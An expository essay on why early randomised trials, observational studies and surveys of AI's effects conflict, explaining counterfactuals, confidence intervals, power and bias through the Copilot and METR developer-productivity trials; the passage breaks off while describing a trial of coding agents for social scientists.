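# Why early evidence on the effects of deployed AI is so often contradictory

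## How the effect of a deployed AI system is measured

When companies, schools and hospitals start using an AI system, researchers try to measure its effects, and in the first years of a technology their results often conflict. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that software developers with an AI coding assistant finished a programming task 56% faster than developers without one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower.

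Both results come from randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of study. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the evidence on productivity as contradictory "at first reading", and studies of AI tutors and of medical AI conflict in much the same way. Sometimes one of the two studies is wrong, but both can also be right about different things. Telling these cases apart requires a few ideas that statisticians and evaluators of public programmes worked out long before chatbots existed.

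### What an effect is

The effect of an AI system on someone's work, learning or health is the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened to the same person, over the same period, without it. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes. For example, a developer who fixes a bug in forty minutes with an assistant cannot go back and fix it for the first time without one. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?*, an introduction from a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, uses the standard term for the unobserved outcome, the counterfactual. Researchers infer it from a comparison group of people who do not have the system but are as similar as possible to those who do.

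The measured effect of an AI system depends on what it is compared with, so evaluators need to specify what "without the system" means. An AI tutor may look excellent compared with no help, average compared with a good textbook and poor compared with a human tutor. In its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, the UK Government therefore asks evaluators to document what business as usual consists of before the AI system is introduced. The comparison can also change over time. Once free chatbots are widely available, people in a group "without AI" may use them often, which shrinks the measured effect even though the product has not changed.

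A benchmark measures what a model can do alone, without human users. It is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a computer usually scores the model's answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials of AI, distinguishes benchmarks from trials because a benchmark does not assign people to work with or without the system, so a high score cannot establish that the model's users will do better at real tasks. For example, a model may write correct code that a developer then spends half an hour checking, or give sound medical advice to a patient who left out the important symptom.

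In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) call part of this gap "user entropy", meaning the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers, and adapt a tool or give up on it. Benchmarks are designed to remove that variety as noise, but it is much of what anyone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know. Schwartz and Waters have a stake in the argument because they are advocating their own testing forum, but the UK Government makes the same separation in its guidance. It calls technical tests crucial and useful to an evaluation, but still asks for a distinct approach and broader evidence on impact.

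### Trials, observational studies and surveys

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the system. With enough participants, the two groups start out similar on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as patience or talent. If their outcomes later differ by more than chance would produce, the system is the likely cause. Randomising is often easier for software than for, say, a new road, because an administrator can switch access on and off. Evaluators can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or, if everyone already has it, who receives training and encouragement to use it.

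A trial can measure both the effect of being offered an AI system and the effect of using it, which differ when some people ignore the offer. Suppose a school district offers an AI tutor to a random half of its pupils, 40% of those pupils use it, and the offered half scores 2 points higher on a test than the other half. The effect of assignment is 2 points. If the offer did nothing for pupils who ignored it, and nobody in the other half used the tutor, the whole gain came from the 40%, and the effect of use is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points. A district paying for licences for everyone should care about the effect of assignment, though the effect of use may matter more to a pupil who intends to use the tutor.

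Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable only at the start. *Principles and Guidelines* lists many ways in which a trial of AI can go wrong later. Members of the comparison group may pick up the tool from colleagues, which narrows the difference between the groups. The vendor may update the model halfway through. Participants also usually know which group they are in, because it is hard to give someone a placebo chatbot. Some of those without AI may lose heart and work less, which makes the system look more effective than it is, while others may work harder to prove a point, which makes it look less effective.

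Observational studies compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or the same people before and after they adopted it. These studies can be large and can follow real work for years, but they are prone to selection bias because AI use is not randomly assigned. Early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated, so they might have done better anyway. One way to reduce this problem is to compare changes instead of levels. For example, if output rose 12% in teams that adopted an assistant and 8% over the same months in teams that did not, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both sets of teams would have improved equally without the assistant, which researchers cannot confirm from data.

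Surveying users is cheap, and it is the right way to learn whether they enjoy a tool. But to report a tool's effect, users must estimate how they would have done without it, and people are bad at this. In the two coding trials, Peng and colleagues' participants estimated an average gain of 35%, when the measured gain was 56%. Becker and colleagues' developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down. These errors run in opposite directions, so a reader cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from what users report.

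### Reading the numbers

A trial produces a single estimate, which would have been somewhat different with different participants. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the 56% estimate in Peng and colleagues' trial, the interval ran from 21% to 89%, which is wide but excludes both zero and a slowdown of 19%. The "95%" describes the method. If researchers calculated such intervals for many sound studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations, including the belief that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. The interval also accounts only for chance, so a badly biased study can still have a narrow one.

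Many reports say only that a result is "significant" if its confidence interval excludes zero or "not significant" if it includes zero, and this creates apparent disagreements between studies. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that each find a difference of exactly 3, with the second trial twice as precise as the first. The intervals run from about −1 to 7 and from about 1 to 5. A headline writer would report that only the second trial found an effect, even though both trials measured the same thing and got the same estimate.

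Even equally good trials would often differ in whether they find a significant effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the system has an effect of that size, the chance that exactly one of two such trials finds a significant result is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

Percentages work well for changes in how long a task takes, but test scores are harder to compare because every test has its own scale. Education researchers therefore usually divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. If scores on a maths test have a standard deviation of 15 points and pupils with an AI tutor average 3 points more than the rest, the effect is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the class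 to about the 58th percentile. In a selective school where scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 3 points become 0.3 SD, so the tutor appears to work better even though the gain in points is the same.

Meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate and gives more precise studies more weight. The usual weights are proportional to the square of precision, so a trial that is twice as precise counts four times as much. If the less precise of Greenland and colleagues' two imaginary trials had found an effect of 6 instead of 3, and the other, twice as precise, had still found 3, the pooled effect would be (1 × 6 + 4 × 3) ÷ 5 = 3.6. The pooled interval would be narrower than that of either trial.

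Pooling studies reduces chance error, but it can leave a shared bias intact, and if the effects really vary, the average may not be true of anyone. A good meta-analysis therefore also reports heterogeneity, the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. Heterogeneity can be large even when every study asks the same question. *Competition and moral behavior*, a study from outside AI, randomly divided participants among 45 experimental designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied more than chance would explain, with a test statistic of 161.5 where chance alone would produce about 44.

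Pre-registration, the last of these tools, makes it much harder for a team that measures ten outcomes to report the one that looks best, because the team publicly files its questions, outcomes and planned analysis before it sees the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all of which had been registered, 2 did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might have presented as the main result before registration. This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too (there may have been fewer good new heart drugs), so registration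 probably does not explain the whole drop.

### True differences, bias and chance

These ideas fit into one line of arithmetic:

*a study's estimate = the true effect for its users, tasks, tool and outcome + bias + chance*

Bias here means an error that would recur in the same direction if the researchers repeated the study in the same way. Chance error would average out over many repeats. Quadrupling the number of participants halves the typical chance error but leaves the bias unchanged. Two studies can therefore disagree because the true effects they measure differ, because at least one study is biased, or because of chance. Real disagreements may well involve all three.

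Each study measures an effect for its own users, tasks, tool and outcome, so there is no single effect of "AI on programming" that every study should find. A tool can save a novice an hour on a small new program and delay an expert by ten minutes on a large old one. Perfect trials of these two cases would have opposite results.

In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much differences in population, design and analysis matter in social science, using 86 sets of results that selective publication could not have affected. They calculated the factor by which a typical study's margin of error would have to grow to cover the real variation between studies. The median factor was 1.08 when only the population changed, 3.36 when the experimental design changed, and 4.08 when different analysts tackled the same question. The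 last two figures rest on only five papers, three from psychology and two from economics, so they should not be applied directly to AI tutors or cancer screening. They do suggest that two honest studies with the same title may not have asked the same question. The figure for analysts is harder to interpret as real variation, because where analysts worked on the same data and the question was clear, the true answer was the same for all of them and some of their estimates must have been wrong.

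Differences in true effects, bias and chance are all likely to make early studies of a technology disagree. True effects differ because novices and experts are trying the tool on very different tasks while its makers keep changing it. Bias is likely because the first users are often volunteers and the first studies often come from the company that sells the product. Chance has a large effect on the results because the first trials tend to be small.

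Small trials and selective publication also make each other worse. Suppose a tool truly raises scores by 0.4 SD and a team tests it with 30 people in each group. The trial has only about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result, which requires an estimate above roughly 0.5 SD. If journals publish only the significant trials, every published positive result will exaggerate the benefit, even if no one cheats.

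In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, Ioannidis (2006) described a pattern that published results can follow, which he called the Proteus phenomenon. The first study of a question reports a very large effect, because impressive findings get published first. A contradictory study comes next, because contradicting the first result is now newsworthy too. Later studies find effects between these two extremes. Ioannidis was writing about biomedical research and noted that nobody yet knew how common the pattern was across disciplines. It may fit AI imperfectly, because the link between a gene and a disease doesn't change while researchers study it, but a coding assistant may have changed substantially before a second team begins its study. Later estimates therefore need not fall between the first two.

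## Trials of coding assistants, from 56% faster to 19% slower

Peng and colleagues ran their trial in the spring of 2022, and Becker and colleagues ran theirs in the first half of 2025. In between, three large companies tested a coding assistant on their own developers and found a moderate gain. Developers now use much more capable tools than those tested in any of these trials, so the results don't show how AI affects programmers today. The trials are still the best-documented case of sound studies of similar products producing opposite results.

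### What each trial did

Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft or GitHub, tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed. They hired 95 freelancers through the website Upwork and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone's task was to write a toy web server that reads a request for a file and returns the right response. Participants could see the twelve automatic tests that checked their code, and timing stopped when the code first passed all twelve. Finishing within half an hour earned $160, while taking more than two and a half hours earned $20.

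The 35 developers who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161, so "56% faster" means that the Copilot group took 56% less time. About a quarter of the participants did not finish and are left out of the comparison, so the two groups are no longer exactly those formed by random assignment.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials that companies had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft offered it to about half of 1,746 developers from September 2022. Accenture, a consulting and IT services company, offered it to 61% of 320 developers from July 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers to use it, in random order, over several weeks in autumn 2023. The main outcome was the weekly number of pull requests, which are developers' proposals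 to add finished pieces of code to a shared project.

Using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. That estimate applies to developers who used the tool, and 30–40% never tried it. At Microsoft and Accenture, being offered Copilot raised pull requests by only about 5% in the months before the comparison group got access, with an interval from −2% to 12%. Because that interval includes zero, a manager could not have been confident that handing out licences alone would produce any gain.

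Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

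The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but by the developers' own forecasts they also happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

*log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error*

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the percentage effect is e^β − 1. Developers took 19% more time when they could use AI, and METR (2026) gives the interval as +2% to +39%.

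| Trial | When | Developers | Work | Tool | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 95 freelancers | One set task | GitHub Copilot | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Cui and colleagues | September 2022–December 2023 | About 5,000 at three companies | Ordinary work | GitHub Copilot | 26% more pull requests (6% to 46% more) |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 246 of their own tasks | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |

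### How much a small trial can tell

The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount it would vary by chance if the study were repeated. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. METR's interval is 37 points wide, so the standard error of its estimate is about 37 ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 9.4 points.

Suppose AI had really cut these developers' time by 10%. A trial of the same precision would still show a slowdown about one time in eleven. Becker and colleagues worked with logarithms, and on that scale a 10% saving is 0.105 and the standard error is 0.079. Chance would therefore have to raise the estimate by more than 1.33 standard errors, which has a probability of about 9% on a bell curve.

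That is the chance of seeing any slowdown. A slowdown of 19% or more would occur in about one in 5,000 trials if AI actually cut task time by 10%, and in about one in 70 if AI made no difference. So the trial is decent evidence against a speed-up in this setting, but weaker evidence that the slowdown was near 19%.

Before a trial starts, researchers can work out how many people they need. To detect a difference δ between two equal groups with 80% power, when individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the number needed in each group is

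*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²*

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.4 SD, for example, takes about 100 people per group. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed.

Thousands of developers were barely enough for Cui and colleagues because weekly output varied so much. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers made about 0.86 pull requests a week with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a developer made none. With one week of data per developer, detecting a 26% increase would take about 700 developers per group. But if only 40% of those offered the tool use it, the average increase falls to about 10%, and the trial would need about 4,400 per group. Following developers for many weeks reduces these numbers, but an extra week from the same developer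 adds less information than a week from a new one, because one person's weeks tend to be similar.

The number of participants can also be misleading. The manufacturer supplied about 60% of the developers, but its estimate gets only 6% of the weight in the pooled result because everyone there had access to the assistant within weeks. The estimated gains were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the remaining 204 developers, pull requests fell by an estimated 39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including that trial would lower the pooled gain from 26% to 21%.

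METR's trial has a different problem because its 246 tasks come from only 16 people. Tasks by the same person share that person's habits and codebase, so each extra task partly repeats information from the earlier ones. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With about 15 tasks per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 246 tasks would carry as much information as about 100 independent ones.

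That correction is meant for trials that assign each person to a single group. METR randomized individual tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI. This largely cancelled out differences in the developers' speed, but not differences in how much AI helped them. If the effect varied between developers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 16 developers would typically differ from the average for all similar developers by 20 ÷ √16 = 5 points, even if each of them did a thousand tasks. The actual error would be somewhat larger, because one developer contributed 28 tasks and another only 2.

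Becker and colleagues' main interval does not allow for this. They argue that it doesn't need to, because they randomised tasks and did not pick the developers at random from any population. When they grouped the errors by developer, the interval hardly changed, and when they resampled developers and then tasks, it became somewhat wider. The interval is therefore best read as describing these 16 people. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, called the error bars "made up", though he found the observations of how developers worked interesting. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, concluded that the data were compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

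### Whether chance explains the gap

Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Peng and colleagues' result and METR's. The estimates are 75 percentage points apart, and their intervals do not overlap. Peng and colleagues' standard error is about 17 points and METR's about 9, so the standard error of the difference is √(17² + 9²), or roughly 20 points. A gap of almost four standard errors would arise by chance in about one in 7,000 pairs of trials. If METR's true standard error were twice as large, it would still arise in only about one in 300.

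Chance may well have widened the gap, since both trials were small and both results were striking enough to attract attention. But most of the gap must come from bias or from real differences in what the trials measured.

The gap between the company trials and Peng and colleagues' result is larger than it looks. Someone who needs 56% less time per task can do 126% more tasks in an hour, while Copilot users at the three companies produced only 26% more. Cui and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller at work because some real coding tasks suit Copilot less well, and because developers spend only part of their time coding and may not use all the time they save to write more code.

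### What else differed between the trials

Tool quality is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the later tool was more capable. Copilot in 2022 completed code, whereas Cursor in 2025 could search a project, edit files and run commands. All else equal, METR's developers should have gained more. They may have given the more capable tool larger jobs, which then took time to supervise. Screen recordings of 74 tasks offer some support for this. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible.

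The tasks differed much more. A simple web server is a common exercise, and the model behind Copilot had probably seen many in training. Erich Grunewald made a similar point in a 2022 comment on Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022), and expected the result to be an upper bound on Copilot's benefits. METR's developers were fixing bugs and adding features in projects that were about ten years old on average, where a change in one file could break something in another.

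They also knew those projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. In the METR trial, AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they had often done before. One maintainer of a specialised part of a codebase saw "no way" that the agent could do better. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues warn that their trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

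Developers with less general programming experience also seem to gain more, though the evidence is thin. They did in Peng and colleagues' trial, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. At Microsoft, newer employees increased their output by 27–39% on three measures and longer-serving ones by 8–13%, but these differences were not significant either. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial had six years of experience on average, so they were not beginners, and knowing the particular code may matter more than years in the profession.

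The trials also held code to different standards. Participants in Peng and colleagues' trial were done when their code passed twelve tests. In METR's projects, another developer usually reviewed the code, which had to follow the project's conventions and come with suitable tests and documentation. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In preliminary work, METR found that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often produce the core of a solution to tasks from these projects while leaving out documentation or important tests. Such code could pass in Peng and colleagues' trial but need another hour of work in METR's.

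Finally, the trials measured different things. METR measured the developer's total time on a task, including changes after review, and fixed the list of tasks before randomizing them. The company trials counted pull requests. Becker and colleagues object that this count can rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces, but Cui and colleagues argue that a company's conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a higher share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is somewhat reassuring about quality there. At Accenture, however, the share of code builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

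Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the 75-point gap each one explains. I think familiarity with the code and the standard the code had to meet matter most, because METR's recordings and interviews support both.

### Objections to the METR trial

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for their result. They judged that five probably contributed, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. They found unclear evidence on ten others and evidence against the remaining six.

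A common objection is that the developers did not know how to use the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues answer that they trained everyone, that developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and that leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. Their data at first suggested a speed-up of about 25% for people with more than 50 hours of practice, but that estimate came from one developer. A second developer later told them that he had also had more than 50 hours, and adding his tasks brought the estimate to roughly zero. The trial therefore cannot rule out that expert Cursor users would have worked faster with it.

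Developers may also have used AI too much because they knew they were in a study of AI, and some said so. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) reports that developers who described their use as normal accounted for only 70 of the 246 tasks. They lost less time than the others but still did not gain any. AI may therefore have slowed people using it as they ordinarily would by less than 19%.

Another possibility is that developers did more with AI, such as adding features or tests they would otherwise have skipped. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who reported expanding their tasks also had a smaller slowdown than those who did not. The authors told Newman that line counts are very noisy, partly because of automatically generated files, and that they saw little difference in the work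 when they read it.

Developers reported their own hours, which led others to doubt the timing. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by reported times and 25% by recording length. Unfinished tasks are not much of a problem either. Developers never got to seven of the tasks without AI and six of those with it, and the developers who finished everything were 21% slower with AI.

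METR has weaker answers on two points. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they felt freshest. Nobody reported doing this, but METR could not check. People who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to join a trial that took it away for half their tasks. This problem became severe when METR tried to repeat the experiment.

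One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it "quite plausible" that early-2025 tools had slowed people down on the selected tasks, and objected mainly to broader interpretations of the result. Becker and colleagues also say that their result does not show that AI fails to help most developers, and that later systems might speed up even the developers they studied. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that developers were gaining more from AI than they had in early 2025.

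### What developers believed

METR's developers forecast a 24% time saving before they started, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% saving and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

METR (2025) considers the evidence for this gap between believed and measured speed stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself, and more likely to apply elsewhere. The measured interval supports the first claim. Its lower end, 2% more time, is close to no effect but still 22 points from what the developers believed, so they would have been badly wrong even if AI had made no difference to their speed.

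The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some sense of where AI would be useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. A survey might therefore identify which tasks suit a tool but get its average effect completely wrong.

Part of the explanation may be that working with AI felt easier, which is a benefit even when it doesn't save time. Several developers said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

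Peng and colleagues' trial gives another reason to be cautious about surveys. On average, developers who had used Copilot estimated a 35% gain, and so did those who had worked without it and only watched a one-minute demonstration video.

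## A repeat trial in which developers did not want to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed its earlier result. By then, open-source developers were adopting coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Six months later, METR published its estimates but warned against relying on them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

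### Results of the second trial

Ten of the 57 participants had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, METR chose at random whether participants could use AI on each task they submitted. The data cover more than 800 tasks. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two groups about a third of the time.

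The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. On a logarithmic scale, the original 19% slowdown is +0.17 and the returning developers' 18% saving is −0.20, a difference of 0.37, or about 2.3 standard errors. If the true effect had stayed the same, a change this large would occur in only about one in 40 pairs of trials. This figure is rough, partly because ten people took part in both trials. The other six of the original 16 developers didn't return, and if AI had slowed them the most, their absence would explain part of the improvement.

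### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR found it harder to recruit developers and to keep them in the trial. The lower pay probably contributed, but METR concluded from interviews and surveys that the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. If the developers who expect the most also gain the most, their absence makes the measured speed-up too small.

Developers' expectations are an imperfect guide to how much time AI saves them, since those in the first trial believed AI was helping when it was slowing them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that, in the new data, AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. This is weak evidence of a connection between expectations and gains, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly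 to get a large difference and did not calculate the uncertainty.

Among developers who did take part, 30–50% said in surveys that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured speed-up too small.

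For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 60% on the other 20, which suit an agent well. The true average saving is

*(80 × 5% + 20 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 16%*

If the developer withholds 15 of the 20 tasks that suit an agent, the trial contains 85 tasks and the average saving among them is

*(80 × 5% + 5 × 60%) ÷ 85 ≈ 8%*

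If the developer withholds all 20 tasks, the average measured saving falls to 5%. Randomisation still produces a valid estimate for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work. Withholding tasks can even make an overall speed-up look like a slowdown. If AI made the 80 ordinary tasks take 5% longer, the true average across all 100 would be an 8% saving, but a trial of only those 80 would find a 5% slowdown.

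### Unfinished tasks and unreliable times

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. METR does not say whether this raised or lowered its estimate of how much AI helped. If developers gave up on tasks that were taking longer than expected, the finished tasks without AI would be the quicker ones, and AI would look less helpful than it was. The estimate might hardly change if they gave up for unrelated reasons.

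Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Logging the whole period includes time spent on other work and makes the speed-up look too small, while logging only the minutes spent instructing the agent may leave out time lost in switching between tasks, which makes the speed-up look too large. Some participants also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

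METR considers these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks, so it thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It also believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI, who are of particular interest for forecasting its effects.

TFD roughly corrected for the missing tasks and developers. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by 6%, and the largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. These assumptions deliberately favour a large speed-up, but the true saving could still be larger. The developer who avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty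 without expected AI to save 90% of the time on them.

### Estimates from transcripts and a survey

Another approach is to observe people who already use AI and estimate how long their work would have taken without it. For METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the output. Deng measured the time people spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person.

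Deng calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain in productivity. When she compared the model's estimates with 34 estimates by staff, the model's were usually longer. The transcripts leave out work done without Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The ten-minute periods may also miss time people spent reading the agent's work without typing.

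The person with the largest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. If running several agents raises productivity, METR's first trial may have understated the potential benefit of AI, because developers had to complete one task at a time.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was much smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded.

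METR suspects that these answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and people with unusual views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

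On a common scale, where 1 means no change, an 18% time saving is a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.2 times.

| Method | People | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second trial | 10 returning developers | Speed on tasks they agreed to do with or without AI | 1.2 times (interval 0.9 to 1.6) |
| Second trial | 47 new developers | Speed on tasks they agreed to do with or without AI | 1.04 times (interval 0.9 to 1.2) |
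| Transcripts | 7 METR staff | Estimated speed on tasks done with Claude Code | 1.5 to 13 times |
| Survey | 349 technical workers | Self-reported speed | 3 times (median) |
| Survey | 349 technical workers | Self-reported value of work | 1.4 to 2 times (medians) |

### Task substitution

These figures could differ a lot even if every measurement were accurate, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

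The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so on old tasks the engineer is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so on new tasks the engineer is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times as fast. The gain in value lies between the two. For example, if the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, which is 1.41 times as much.

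The three answers move further apart when AI helps more. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same formula gives 1.67 times for old tasks, 2.24 times for value and 3 times for new tasks. The figure for value always falls between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose tasks to produce as much value as possible. The order can change if they misjudge how much AI helps or choose tasks for other reasons, as they may.

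METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI lets them do it with little effort. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, such as building a tool to visualise how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. In Deng's study, one staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Employees at Anthropic said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. Such work may be useful, but the hours it would have taken by hand aren't really hours saved, because nobody would have spent them.

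Deng's transcripts record new tasks, and survey respondents were probably thinking of new tasks when they reported their speed. The tasks in METR's trials are somewhere between old and new, because developers chose them knowing that they might have to do them without AI. Task substitution could therefore explain why the trial estimates are lower than the others. But so could exaggeration in surveys and developers withholding tasks from the trial, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

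METR considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI, instead of assigning each task separately. Developers would then have less reason to withhold tasks, but even more might refuse to join, because half of them would have to give up AI for the entire trial.

METR's newest experiment avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Each used one of two Claude models, chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold tasks or switch to different ones. But this pilot compares two models on a single task, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with working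 without AI.

### People who choose AI and people chosen at random

METR's second trial probably underestimated how much AI helps developers, because keen AI users were missing from it. Studies that compare AI users with non-users can overestimate the benefit, because the users may have been more productive to begin with.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) directly compares results from a randomised trial with those of people who had adopted coding agents by choice. From March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada, 248 of whom already used coding agents regularly. They randomly chose 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of free access to Claude Code, and used the remaining 560 as the comparison group.

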